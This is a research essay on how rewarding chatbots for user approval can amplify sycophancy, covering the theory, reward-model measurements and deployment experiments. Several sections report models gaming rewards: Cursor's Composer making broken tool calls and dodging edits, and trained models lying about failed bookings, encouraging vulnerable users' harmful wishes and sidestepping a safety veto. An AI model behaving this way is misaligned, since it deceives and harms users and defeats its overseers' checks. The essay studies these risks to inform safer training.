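Real scores vary among agreeing answers and among corrections. Shapira and colleagues' main result covers this general case. Let $A$ be 1 for an answer that agrees with the false belief and 0 for one that corrects it, and let $p$ be the starting model's chance of agreeing. Training changes the chance of agreement by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(A,\, e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z(x)} = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z(x)}$$

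The covariance, taken over the starting model's answers, is positive exactly when the average exponentiated reward $e^{\beta r}$ is higher among agreeing answers ($m_1$) than among corrections ($m_0$), and agreement rises in exactly those cases. In the invented example at $\beta = 1$, agreement rises by $0.3 \times 0.7 \times (6 - 1) / 2.5 = 0.42$, from 30% to 72%.

When optimisation is weak (small β), a positive reward gap is enough to raise $p$. In this case $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, so $p$ rises by roughly $\beta\,p\,(1-p)$ times the reward gap. At $\beta = 0.1$, this approximation gives a rise of 3.8 percentage points in the example, and the exact rise is 3.9.

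Under strong training, a few answers with very high scores can matter more than the average score. Suppose that all agreeing answers score 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth is so clear and kind that it scores 5. Corrections average 0.5, so the reward gap is positive, and weak training at $\beta = 0.1$ raises agreement from 30% to 31%. At $\beta = 1$, the few corrections that score 5 outweigh the other answers, and agreement falls to 7%. If the rare high-scoring answers were agreeing ones instead, strong training could increase agreement even if corrections scored higher on average.

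The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the starting model nearly always does the same thing. Shapira and colleagues conclude that amplification effectively disappears if the model is confident in its own knowledge regardless of what the user believes. But training can still increase agreement with a false belief unless the model starts out never agreeing with it. With a 6 to 1 preference, a model that starts out agreeing 1% of the time ends up agreeing 6% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 27% at $\beta = 2$.

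Such a model also produces few mixed pairs, but a reward model can learn from other subjects that users like agreement, and then favor agreement on this subject too.

### Choosing the best of several answers

Developers can also use a reward model without training the chat model any further. In best-of-N, the chat model writes $N$ answers to a message and the service shows the one with the highest score. The change in the chance of agreement is then

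$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(A,\, U^{N-1}\big)$$

where $U$ is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the answer in question. As $N$ grows, the very top of the ranking matters more, so agreement rises if agreeing answers are overrepresented there.

Because only the ranking counts, a tiny reward gap can have a large effect if the scores vary little for other reasons. In the simplified example, all agreeing answers have the same score and all corrections have a lower one, so the service shows an agreeing answer whenever at least one of the $N$ answers agrees. That happens 51% of the time with two answers, 76% with four and 94% with eight. These percentages are the same whether users prefer agreement by 1.2 to 1 or by 6 to 1.

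In practice the scores overlap, so the size of the gap matters again. If the scores within each class followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, choosing the higher-scoring of two answers would raise agreement from 30% to 32% with the slight preference and to 47% with the strong one.

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, observed this kind of increase with real models. They asked the chat model OpenChat-3.5 for feedback on 300 poems, sometimes adding that the user really liked or really disliked the poem. GPT-4 judged whether the user's opinion had made the feedback more positive. When they used the reward model UltraRM to choose from more answers, up to 32, the feedback followed the user's opinion more closely. The users were simulated, and the experiment measured flattery and unfair criticism rather than agreement with false facts.

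### Training on the answers that users kept

Instead of building preference pairs, a developer could train the next model to imitate the answers that users kept. In the invented example, users keep 90% of agreeing answers and 60% of corrections, so each round of training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. Agreement rises from 30% to 39% after one round, 49% after two, 59% after three and 96% after ten.

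Each round has a smaller effect than training on the pairs, which raises agreement to 72% in a single run at $\beta = 1$. But when users regenerate answers for unrelated reasons, the lean in the pairs weakens while the ratio of 1.5 stays the same.

Repeating the training has the same effect as optimising more strongly. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) studied models trained repeatedly on outputs that users had picked from several candidates, as people do with AI-generated images. They proved that with a very large number of candidates, $t$ rounds are equivalent to preference training at $\beta = t$. If the rounds continue with no other data added, the model eventually produces only the outputs with the highest reward. A series of updates that each looked harmless could therefore strongly amplify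 a small tilt in users' choices.

Other training data can limit the drift. If half of the data in each round came from a fixed collection of answers that agreed with the false belief 30% of the time, agreement in the example would level off at 40%. Real developers mix in a lot of other data, so the path towards complete agreement shows the risk of training without it and is not a forecast.

### Do real reward models favour agreement?

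Shapira and colleagues measured the reward gap on questions from SycophancyEval, a set of tests that Sharma and colleagues built from question-answering benchmarks such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. The tests simulate a user's mistaken belief in two ways. In some, the user suggests an answer in the first message, for example that muscle turns into fat without exercise, and adds that they aren't sure. In others, the user says the model's first answer doesn't seem right and asks if the model is sure.

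For each message, they generated 64 answers under an instruction to support the user's view and 64 under an instruction to be accurate and to correct the user. They then scored all 128 answers with three public reward models trained on human comparisons. The models had about 0.4 billion, 3 billion and 7 billion parameters.

The reward gap was positive for roughly 30–40% of the messages. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first answer. Premise 3 therefore holds for a large minority of these messages, but for most, the average correction scored higher. The share doesn't measure the size of the gaps, many of which may have been small.

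To test whether the gap predicted changes in behaviour, the researchers divided the messages by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N to answers from a different chat model. As $N$ increased, agreement rose on the messages with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative gap, as the theory predicts. This suggests that a gap measured on one model's answers carries over to another's. The test doesn't show where the gap came from, because the researchers used the same reward model to divide the messages and choose the answers.

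They also found more agreement in the chat model after reinforcement learning than before it. This fits the theory, but they compared only one pair of models. And since most messages had a negative gap, it isn't obvious that the measured gaps would explain an overall increase.

The two instructions probably produced answers that differed in style as well as agreement. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the agreeing answers may have scored higher because of their encouraging tone, and they did not control for length or sentiment. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) largely avoided this problem by adding a suggested answer to the user's message and checking which answer scored highest. It used only questions where the reward model scored the correct answer highest without a suggestion, so ignorance can't explain the results.

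| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer: it scores highest | User suggests the right answer: it scores highest |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

The right-hand column would be 100% if the extra sentence made no difference. DeBERTa's 60% suggests that almost any change to the message can disrupt its scores, so its 63% isn't clear evidence of a preference for agreement. The stronger models are more informative. Skywork-Qwen-8B scored the right answer highest 96% of the time when the user suggested it, but a wrong suggestion led it to score the wrong answer highest in 24% of cases.

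These results are the best support for premise 3, although they come from test questions and simulated users. As far as the published descriptions show, none of the reward models was trained on a chat service's regenerations. Their scores may also reflect things other than human preferences. Shapira and colleagues suggest that feedback based on rules or AI judges could avoid copying people's biases, but AI judges can be biased in the same way. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that adds up scores for named behaviours, with weights fitted to the preferences of Gemma, an open model from Google. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which Gemma was supposed to follow, explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the fitted weight for sycophancy was positive.

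### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose to cancel the effect by lowering the score of answers that agree with a false belief:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}(x, y) = r(x, y) - \lambda\,A(x, y)$$

The smallest penalty that prevents agreement from rising above its starting level is

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

The penalty is zero if training would reduce agreement without it. In the invented example, the penalty is 1.79 at every β, which exactly cancels the reward gap and leaves agreement at 30%. The researchers prove that, among all models that agree no more than the starting model, the resulting model is the closest to the one ordinary training would have produced. The penalty doesn't change the relative chances of different corrections, so training with the reward model can still make the chat model favor clear corrections over confusing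 ones.

The penalty doesn't lower agreement below the initial 30%. A developer who wanted less would need a larger penalty or better training data. Calculating a separate penalty for every message would also be impractical. Shapira and colleagues suggest using one value for all messages with false beliefs, but this only keeps average agreement from rising, and agreement could still increase on some subjects.

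To apply the penalty, a developer needs to know whether the user's belief is false and whether the answer endorses it. Checking the belief requires something close to a fact-checker for every message. Detecting endorsement can be hard because an answer can support a belief through what it leaves out. Training against an imperfect detector also rewards answers that endorse the belief in ways the detector misses.

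If the detector wrongly marks a user's correct belief as false, the penalty could make the model less likely to agree with it. Suppose the starting model would agree 90% of the time and the reward model scores agreement and disagreement equally. A penalty of 1.79 would then reduce agreement to 60% at $\beta = 1$ and to 20% at $\beta = 2$. If the reward model favoured agreement by 1.79 in this case too, the penalty would only cancel that advantage and agreement would stay at 90%.

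Papadatos and Freedman had already tried a similar penalty. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the reward model's internal activity, to recognise sycophantic answers, and subtracted its output from the reward. With this adjusted reward, best-of-N sampling made feedback on the poems depend less on the user's opinion, whereas the original reward had made it depend more. Their test doesn't measure any harm the penalty might do when a user's belief is true, because liking a poem is neither true nor false.

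Fein and colleagues removed the direction in the reward models' internal activity that corresponded to agreement with the user. They couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. The same method worked well for simpler biases, such as scoring answers lower for expressing uncertainty. This suggests that the reward models represent agreement with right and wrong suggestions in much the same way, or at least that a simple correction can't separate the two.

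*From Constitutions to Control* reports a more encouraging result for a reward model that lets developers directly change the weight of named behaviours, including sycophancy. Penalising sycophancy more strongly made the model's verdicts on a text depend less on whether the user had said they liked it, though the user's opinion still had some effect.

Penalising one bias can increase another. When Lamparth and colleagues penalised length in training, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words), but the model expressed more confidence and its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 56% to 41%. The same training without the penalty barely changed confidence or accuracy. The penalty had no clear effect on sycophancy in this experiment.

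Length and agreement are nevertheless connected. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and found that answers taking the person's side were about 125 characters shorter, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. Penalising either agreement or length could therefore increase the other. A developer would have to check for this in the trained model's answers, since tests on a fixed set of old answers can miss it.

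### Where the assumptions fail

The theory assumes the reward stays fixed during training, but users may change as the model does. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses a system in which people's preferences drift towards whatever the model produces. When the model trains only on outputs that people pick, one kind of output can take over permanently if it starts with a large enough lead, and people's preferences shift to match. When every round also includes enough outside data, the system settles into the same stable mix wherever it starts.

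Their experiments used image generators and GPT-2, an old text model, so they show that the mathematics works but not how chat users behave. People could also grow tired of being agreed with, as some Reddit complaints suggest, and the reward gap would then shrink if the developer kept collecting new choices.

The theory also divides answers into those that agree and those that correct. Many real answers do some of both, for example by telling the user with the cold that antibiotics usually don't help but might be worth a try. The experiment with 128 answers per message labelled each answer by the instruction given to the model, but the model may not always have followed it. Some of the questions are also poor tests of false belief. One asks the model for its favourite colour and has the user guess blue, so a positive reward gap on that question is little evidence that users are rewarding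 falsehoods.

Adding a reward for accuracy would make the biggest difference. If the developer in the invented example gives corrections a 1-point bonus for accuracy, training at $\beta = 1$ raises agreement to 49% instead of 72%. A 2-point bonus outweighs users' preference for agreement and reduces agreement to 26%. If users preferred agreement by only 1.2 to 1, a bonus of 0.2 points would be enough to outweigh that preference.

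Users' choices may already contain part of this signal, since truthful answers also tended to win in Sharma and colleagues' analysis. OpenAI says it rewards correctness alongside users' approval, and developers can often check answers in mathematics and code automatically. A medical reference could supply the signal for the question about antibiotics. No such reference exists for a dispute between a tenant and a landlord, and voters in Chatbot Arena preferred the agreeable answer most strongly on moral and interpersonal claims.

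## Experiments that used retries and other behaviour as a reward

A few companies have tested the loop described in premise 4 on real users. They recorded how people reacted to a model's answers, rewarded the kinds of answer that got good reactions, and watched what people did next. One used regenerations. The others used replies, emoji reactions, follow-up messages or accepted code, so their results apply to regenerations only by analogy.

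### Choosing answers that users won't regenerate

Chai is an app in which people chat with characters who play friends, mentors or fictional heroes. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe how the company behind it turned regenerations, which they call retries, into a reward. Each answer $r_i$ gets a label by a simple rule:

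$$y_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the user regenerated } r_i \text{ at least once} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The rule ignores the replacement answer, so it produces no preference pairs. A reward model trained on these labels learns to predict the chance that a user will not retry an answer. In the invented example about false beliefs, that chance was 90% for agreeing answers and 60% for corrections, so the model would rank agreeing answers higher even though its training included no comparisons between two answers to the same message.

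Labels on single answers are cruder than comparisons between pairs, because some users complain much more readily than others, but the loss in accuracy can be small. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) took a dataset of paired answers, threw away one answer from each pair and labelled the rest as good or bad. A reward model trained on these labels was about 3% less accurate at ranking answers than one trained on the full pairs.

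Chai's reward models were versions of GPT-2, a small, old language model, with an extra layer that outputs a probability instead of the next word. The smallest had 124 million parameters. The chatbot was GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, which the researchers had fine-tuned on novels because ordinary dialogue made it bland. For each message, the chatbot wrote four answers, and the user saw the one that the reward model scored highest (best-of-N with N = 4). The chatbot's weights never changed, so the experiment tests selection by a reward model, not training with one.

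In the main test, Irvine and colleagues gave separate groups of new users a chatbot with one of three reward models for 30 days and compared them with a group whose chatbot had none. All the numbers below are relative changes. Retention is the share of new users still using the app on day 30.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention | Regeneration rate |
|---|---|---|---|
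| The user won't regenerate the answer | +3.6% | +24.7% | −7.9% |
| The conversation will continue | +23.6% | +12.1% | −8.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% | −8.2% |

A small model can evidently learn something from regenerations, and using what it learned changed how people behaved. Avoiding answers that users might regenerate barely lengthened conversations but brought many more people back. Rewarding continued conversation lengthened conversations more but increased retention less. The combined reward retained more users than the regeneration reward alone, but the retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points either way, so that difference could easily be chance.

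The last column is more surprising, because the reward model built to prevent regenerations was no better at preventing them than the one built to keep people talking. Chai Research wrote on its company blog that users regenerated around 20% of responses, or 14 million a day. If that rate applied to the test, an 8% fall would leave it above 18%. Most regenerations on Chai must therefore have had causes that choosing among four answers couldn't remove, such as wanting to see another version of a scene. This is consistent with the concern in premise 2 that unrelated reasons obscure much of the signal, but enough of the signal remained to change retention by a quarter.

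A separate test, run for about twelve hours on a mixture of new and existing users, measured how the effect grows with the amount of data. Reward models trained on 1.5 million, 3 million, 6 million and 12 million labelled answers lengthened conversations by 8.6%, 9.0%, 16.0% and 20.6%. A model trained on 12 million answers to predict whether users would continue the conversation lengthened them by 50.9%. These results shouldn't be compared with the 3.6% and 23.6% from the 30-day test, which had different users and apparently a smaller reward model. The researchers also warn against comparing tests run at different times. Within the short test, the benefit was still growing at 12 million answers, which Chai's users would produce in less than a day.

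Regenerations also compared well with explicit ratings. Chai's users gave 84% of the answers they rated the maximum four stars, so a top rating did little to distinguish one answer from another. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by 1.2%, which was within the margin of error, while models designed only to avoid one-star or two-star answers lengthened them by 9% to 10%. Regenerations and low ratings seem to have been more useful to Chai than high ratings.

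There are good reasons to be cautious about these results. The paper looks unfinished. It has "X%" where a result should be, prints the table of regeneration results twice, and still contains an author's reminder to "add a line here discussing hypothesis why". More importantly, nobody measured accuracy. Chai Research contrasts the app with ChatGPT and says people come to it for engaging conversation, storytelling and role-play. A user whose fictional lover refuses to forgive them may regenerate the reply until the lover does. That is a preference for agreement, but it doesn't involve a factual error. Characters who play mentors are more worrying, since people may ask them for real advice.

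Irvine and colleagues say they have released the anonymised conversations and a record of which answers users regenerated. Someone outside the company could therefore count how often users regenerated answers that contradicted them, which might answer more of this question than the paper did. The count would describe people who want entertainment, but it would measure regenerations directly.

### Replies, long replies and happy replies

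Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, used 3.1 million messages that BlenderBot, a public chatbot from Meta, had sent to its users. They trained classifiers to predict from the conversation so far whether the user would reply, whether the reply would be long, and whether it would sound positive or joyful. BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidate answers, and the researchers used a classifier to pick one of them. Unlike Chai, they also checked what the chosen answers were like.

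Crowdworkers compared the picked answers with BlenderBot's usual ones, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each answer was controversial or unfriendly. The rewards for positive or joyful replies applied only when the reply had at least five words.

| Reward | Crowdworkers preferred the new answer | Preferred the usual answer | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the usual BlenderBot) | – | – | 17% | 9% |
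| User replies at all | 32% | 33% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Reply of 20 words or more | 43% | 31% | 17% | 12.5% |
| Reply is positive or neutral | 37.5% | 29% | 13% | 6% |
| Reply is positive | 38% | 31.5% | 9.5% | 6% |
| Reply is joyful | 36.5% | 27% | 8.5% | 6% |

Only the rewards for long replies and joyful replies produced a significant improvement over the usual BlenderBot at the 5% level. The figures in the behaviour columns are also imprecise, because they seem to be based on only 200 answers per row. If so, the rise in unfriendliness from 9% to 12.5% is a difference of seven answers. The halving of controversial answers under the joy reward is better supported.

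The row for any reply at all fits poorly with the suspicion about sycophancy. A bot optimized to get replies can flatter people, but it can also antagonize them, and Pang and colleagues think theirs may have been provoking people into writing one more message. A measure of engagement therefore doesn't necessarily reward agreement.

Rewarding joy is more likely to teach a bot to tell users what they want to hear. A bot that picks replies to make the user happy may avoid unwelcome messages, and corrections are often unwelcome. Pang and colleagues point out that fewer controversial messages could mean less discussion of serious topics such as social justice. But they had no category for agreeing with something false, and the nearest one, insincerity, hardly changed under any of the rewards. The logs also came from small talk with a 3-billion-parameter model, which few people would have asked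 about their health.

### Training on hearts

Han and colleagues went further than either of these and changed the chatbot's weights. Users of Meta AI, Meta's general assistant, give a heart (a "Love reaction") to about one message in a thousand. The researchers chose hearts over thumbs partly because new users who gave more hearts were more likely to still be active in their second week.

Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether an answer would get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, all made without the reward model, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. They recommend using the score to decide which versions to release, but only alongside checks on factuality, helpfulness and safety, because on its own it would mostly favour a positive tone.

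They trained three chatbots on a combination of the heart reward, a helpfulness reward based on expert annotators' choices, and a safety reward. All three had a weight of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, but the weight for hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each chatbot then answered at least a million prompts from live users.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
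| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers to adversarial prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain amounts to only 280 extra hearts per million prompts. The 9.7% gain is barely distinguishable from zero, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 19%. Helpfulness fell by 4% for the cautious version and 16% for the aggressive one.

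The goodbyes are the clearest case of premise 4 on live users. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were about twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. After training with the larger weight, the chatbot used the word four times as often. It sometimes said goodbye turn after turn while the user kept typing, and one high-scoring answer said goodbye in response to a greeting.

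Nobody had asked for the goodbyes. People tend to leave a heart as they finish a pleasant conversation, so goodbyes appeared alongside hearts without causing them. Agreement could spread in the same way. If users put hearts on warm messages, and those messages usually agree with them, a reward model may reward the agreement even where users would have been just as happy with a warm correction.

It is unknown whether the chatbot endorsed more mistakes. It became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and the number of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. But Vennemeyer and colleagues found that praise and agreement with false claims seem to be separate behaviours inside a model, so the more cheerful tone doesn't prove that the chatbot did.

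Han and colleagues found that the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, even though users had given some of the hearts to factual answers they thought were correct. They concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. It also sometimes marked down justified refusals, because people rarely put a heart on a refusal. Filtering the worst examples out of the data hardly helped, so the researchers left them in and relied on the safety reward to compensate. There was no equivalent reward for telling users that they are mistaken, unless the annotators behind the helpfulness reward happened to value it.

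Researchers at Meta later put less trust in users' behaviour. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) report on 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They mention that users regenerate replies, but don't list regenerations among the signals they tried, which were continuing within ten minutes, hearts, thumbs up, thumbs down and written feedback. They found these signals noisy and kept only two, continuing and thumbs up, to help choose training examples. The main reward came from paid annotators' preferences.

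Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement in week-long live tests. The exception was version 12, where the amount of use fell by 2.9% among people who used the characters at all. A reward model preferred version 12's answers to those of the previous version 70.7% of the time on messages from real users, far more than usual, but only 43.7% of the time on messages from Meta's internal testers. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had optimised too hard against an imperfect reward model, and from then on they tried to keep the percentage for real users' messages below 65.

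Their safeguard worked because users noticed something was wrong and drifted away. It would not have caught a model that had learned to agree too much, if users like being agreed with. The quality checks they list have the same gap, because they count preachy answers, unjustified refusals and repeated templates, all of which annoy people, but not answers that leave a false claim uncorrected.

### Turning complaints into better answers

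Follow-up messages can also be used as training data. In a WildChat study at Meta, Jin and colleagues sorted users' messages into types and used those that contained some refinement or complaint, leaving out plain repeats. They had a small Llama model rewrite each disappointing answer in light of the user's next message, then paired the rewrite with the original and marked the rewrite as preferred. They also had a model summarise each user's tastes from earlier conversations and gave the summary to the chatbot during training.

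An AI judge compared the model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones and tried to choose as the user would. It preferred the model's answers 33% of the time before training and 52% after. Ten human participants preferred the trained model to the untrained one 73% of the time. Both tests used old conversations, not live ones.

Much of the benefit came from discarding some of the feedback. Before training, the researchers removed any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original, along with other low-quality examples. Without this filtering, the gain on the simulated users' verdicts shrank from 23.4 points to 2.5. Liu and colleagues, who used no such filter, also had limited success when they trained models directly to repeat answers that users had praised and avoid those they had complained about. Mistral, which had started out very weak, mostly improved, but Vicuna got worse on the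 harder of two sets of questions.

So a reward model's scores determine which complaints count. This could protect a chatbot from users who are wrong, if the reward model gives lower scores to rewrites that give in to false claims. But the protection is probably incomplete, because Fein and colleagues found that even good reward models often favour a wrong answer once the user has suggested it.

Jin and colleagues do report one gain in accuracy, a rise in average scores from 26.5% to 31.8% on four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general reasoning. They had no suitable conversations with real people for this experiment, so they simulated users who pointed to a faulty step in a mathematical solution without saying how to fix it. Every complaint concerned a real error. The result shows that correct complaints can make a model more accurate, but not what happens when a tenth or a half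 of the complaints are wrong.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without rewrites and reward models altogether. They show the model its own earlier answer twice, once as it was and once with the user's next message $o$ already in view, and compare how likely each word now seems:

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

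Here $y_i$ is the next word or part of a word, $y_{<i}$ is the answer up to that point and $x$ is the conversation before it. Training makes words with a positive $A_i$ more likely and words with a negative one less likely. In one example, a user wants a yes or no, gets "YES, water is wet" and complains. After the complaint, the extra words look like a mistake, so the model learns to leave them out. If the next message has nothing to do with the answer, $A_i$ stays near zero and the model learns almost nothing.

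The method depends on how the user's reply changes the probability the model assigns to its first answer. Suppose the user with the cold responds to the correction by insisting that antibiotics have always worked for them. If the model tends to keep its position when users object, the correction will still be likely, and training will leave it alone. In a model that tends to give in, the correction will become less likely after the objection. Training should then make such corrections less likely in future first answers, so the model would start deferring to users before they object.

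Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on about 14,000 WildChat conversations that Shi and colleagues had selected for their feedback, and one of their models, Qwen3-8B, improved slightly on every main benchmark. They are also among the few to test truthfulness. The model's score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, was essentially unchanged, at 36.6% before training and 36.5% after. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests the model didn't absorb its users' misconceptions. But the test doesn't include users who believe the wrong answer, so it doesn't measure whether the model became quicker to give way to them.

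The researchers warn that training on follow-up messages could reward evasive or misleading answers, but it can also reduce flattery. One simulated user disliked filler such as "Good question", and training on that user's replies taught the model to drop it. That user's profile had "sycophancy" in its title, but it only concerned stock phrases at the beginning and end of an answer.

### Code that users keep

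Coding tools offer the best chance of feedback that tracks accuracy, because bad code tends to fail. Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, trains two of its models on what its users do. The simpler one, Tab, suggests the next edit as a programmer types, and the programmer accepts it or carries on typing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with an example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the average reward for making a suggestion is

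$$0.75p - 0.25(1 - p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model does best by speaking up only when it thinks the user is at least 25% likely to accept. The real reward is more complicated, but it works on the same principle. Cursor put out a new version of the model and gathered reactions to it every one and a half to two hours.

The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the total number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Nearly all the improvement came from withholding suggestions that users would have rejected. That is the right behaviour for an autocomplete tool, but a chatbot with the same reward would learn to withhold anything the user was likely to reject, including the correction in the example of the user with the cold.

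Composer, Cursor's other model, carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Cursor can use users' reactions to produce a new version about every five hours. In a live test, the model's edits were 2.3% more likely to stay in the user's code, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied messages. The model also responded 10.3% faster, which may partly explain users' better reactions. On Chai, adding a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%.

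Cursor's Composer model learned two ways to earn reward without doing better work. Cursor discarded examples in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to make a broken call when it was likely to fail. Later it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed both behaviours and changed the reward.

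Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder with real users than in a simulation, because people trying to get something done won't tolerate it. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. Both points are reasonable when a user needs a working program the same day. They are weaker when mistakes take longer to show, or when a user asked for the wrong thing and happily keeps the result.

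### What nobody tested

None of the published accounts reports a test of whether the model became more likely to agree with false claims. The accuracy checks that come closest to such a test vary a good deal.

| Work | Behaviour used | Nearest check on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Irvine and colleagues | Regenerations, continued conversation, star ratings | None |
| Pang and colleagues | Replies, their length and their mood | AI judgements of insincerity |
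| Han and colleagues | Hearts | Helpfulness score based on annotators' choices |
| Nie and colleagues | Continued conversation, thumbs up | Standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code |
| Jin and colleagues | Complaints and refinements | Mathematics and science questions |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | Any follow-up message | TruthfulQA and general knowledge |
| Jackson and colleagues (Composer) | Reactions to edits and answers | In-house coding tests |

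None of these checks involves a user who believes something false. They measure only knowledge, so a model can pass them all and still abandon a right answer when someone disputes it.

The evidence on engagement is much better. Using people's behaviour as a reward, including simply whether they regenerated an answer, can bring them back to an app, and stronger optimisation can make a model regularly repeat an accidental pattern in the data. This makes premise 4 believable for whatever users' behaviour favours. But more engagement is not by itself a sign of more agreement. People may have returned to Chai because the stories were better, and BlenderBot became more argumentative when it was rewarded for getting any kind of reply.

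Meta had three versions of one chatbot that differed only in how much weight they gave to hearts, but it did not test whether agreement with users rose along with the goodbyes. It could have done so with little effort by asking all three versions the same few hundred questions, with and without a user who believes the wrong answer.

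## What happened when users' approval was used as a reward

In two cases, people looked at how a model's answers changed when its developer rewarded it for users' approval. One is an experiment with simulated users, and the other is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. Both used thumbs ratings rather than regenerations.

### Simulated users who approve of bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, on ratings from users simulated by a language model. The training method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), needs only individual answers marked as good or bad, which is what a chat service gets from thumbs ratings. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the latest version of the model and trained it on the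 ones with especially good or bad ratings.

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs or stealing | Encourage the wish, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking had failed | Claim that it had worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky first step, such as trying smoking | A good experience after taking the step | Leave out the drawbacks |
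| Political questions | Agreement with their own views | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

Before training, the model tended to agree with users about politics and sometimes gave bad advice on risky steps, but otherwise it behaved well. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. Larger models did the same, including Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

The booking results are the most relevant to accuracy. Users can't see that the booking system has returned an error, so they rate a false confirmation higher than an honest report of the error. They don't need to be vain or gullible to do this, because they have no way to detect the lie, much as the user with a cold can't tell which answer about antibiotics is right.

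Williams and colleagues wrote the preference for bad answers into their simulated users, so they assumed premise 1 and tested premise 4. They call the set-up for risky steps unrealistic and don't think most people would reward a therapist for encouraging drug use. They therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Most had backgrounds suggesting independence, and these users gave sensible ratings. The rest seemed gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded encouragement.

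When only 2% of users were easily swayed, the model still learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could identify these users even when their descriptions didn't say they were gullible. This fits the theory of how training amplifies preferences, in which the best trained model is worked out separately for each message. If a message reveals what sort of person wrote it, the good judgement of the other 98% doesn't protect that person.

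User feedback in particular risks teaching a model to tailor its answers to the individual user, because users reveal a lot about themselves in the same conversations they rate. A paid rater who judges other people's conversations reveals nothing to the model, so the model can at most learn what pleases raters in general.

### Safeguards that hid the problem

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety training data, including HH-RLHF, into every round. This didn't help much in the therapy setting, even when such data made up three quarters of the total.

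The second safeguard was to have GPT-4o-mini veto harmful conversations before the model trained on them. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions tested worked best in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, the veto removed most of the bad examples, but the model still learned harmful habits from the borderline ones that got through. In the booking setting, the veto stopped the model from lying about the booking, but the model learned to discourage users from travelling instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. The user then never discovers that the booking failed, and a reviewer would have trouble spotting anything wrong.

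Standard tests failed to detect much of this behaviour. The trained models often scored about the same as the original model on two sycophancy tests and a toxicity test, and there was no difference when only 2% of users were easily swayed. Adding safety data improved the scores but did not fix the behaviour in the therapy setting, so a developer relying on these tests could wrongly conclude that the safety data had worked.

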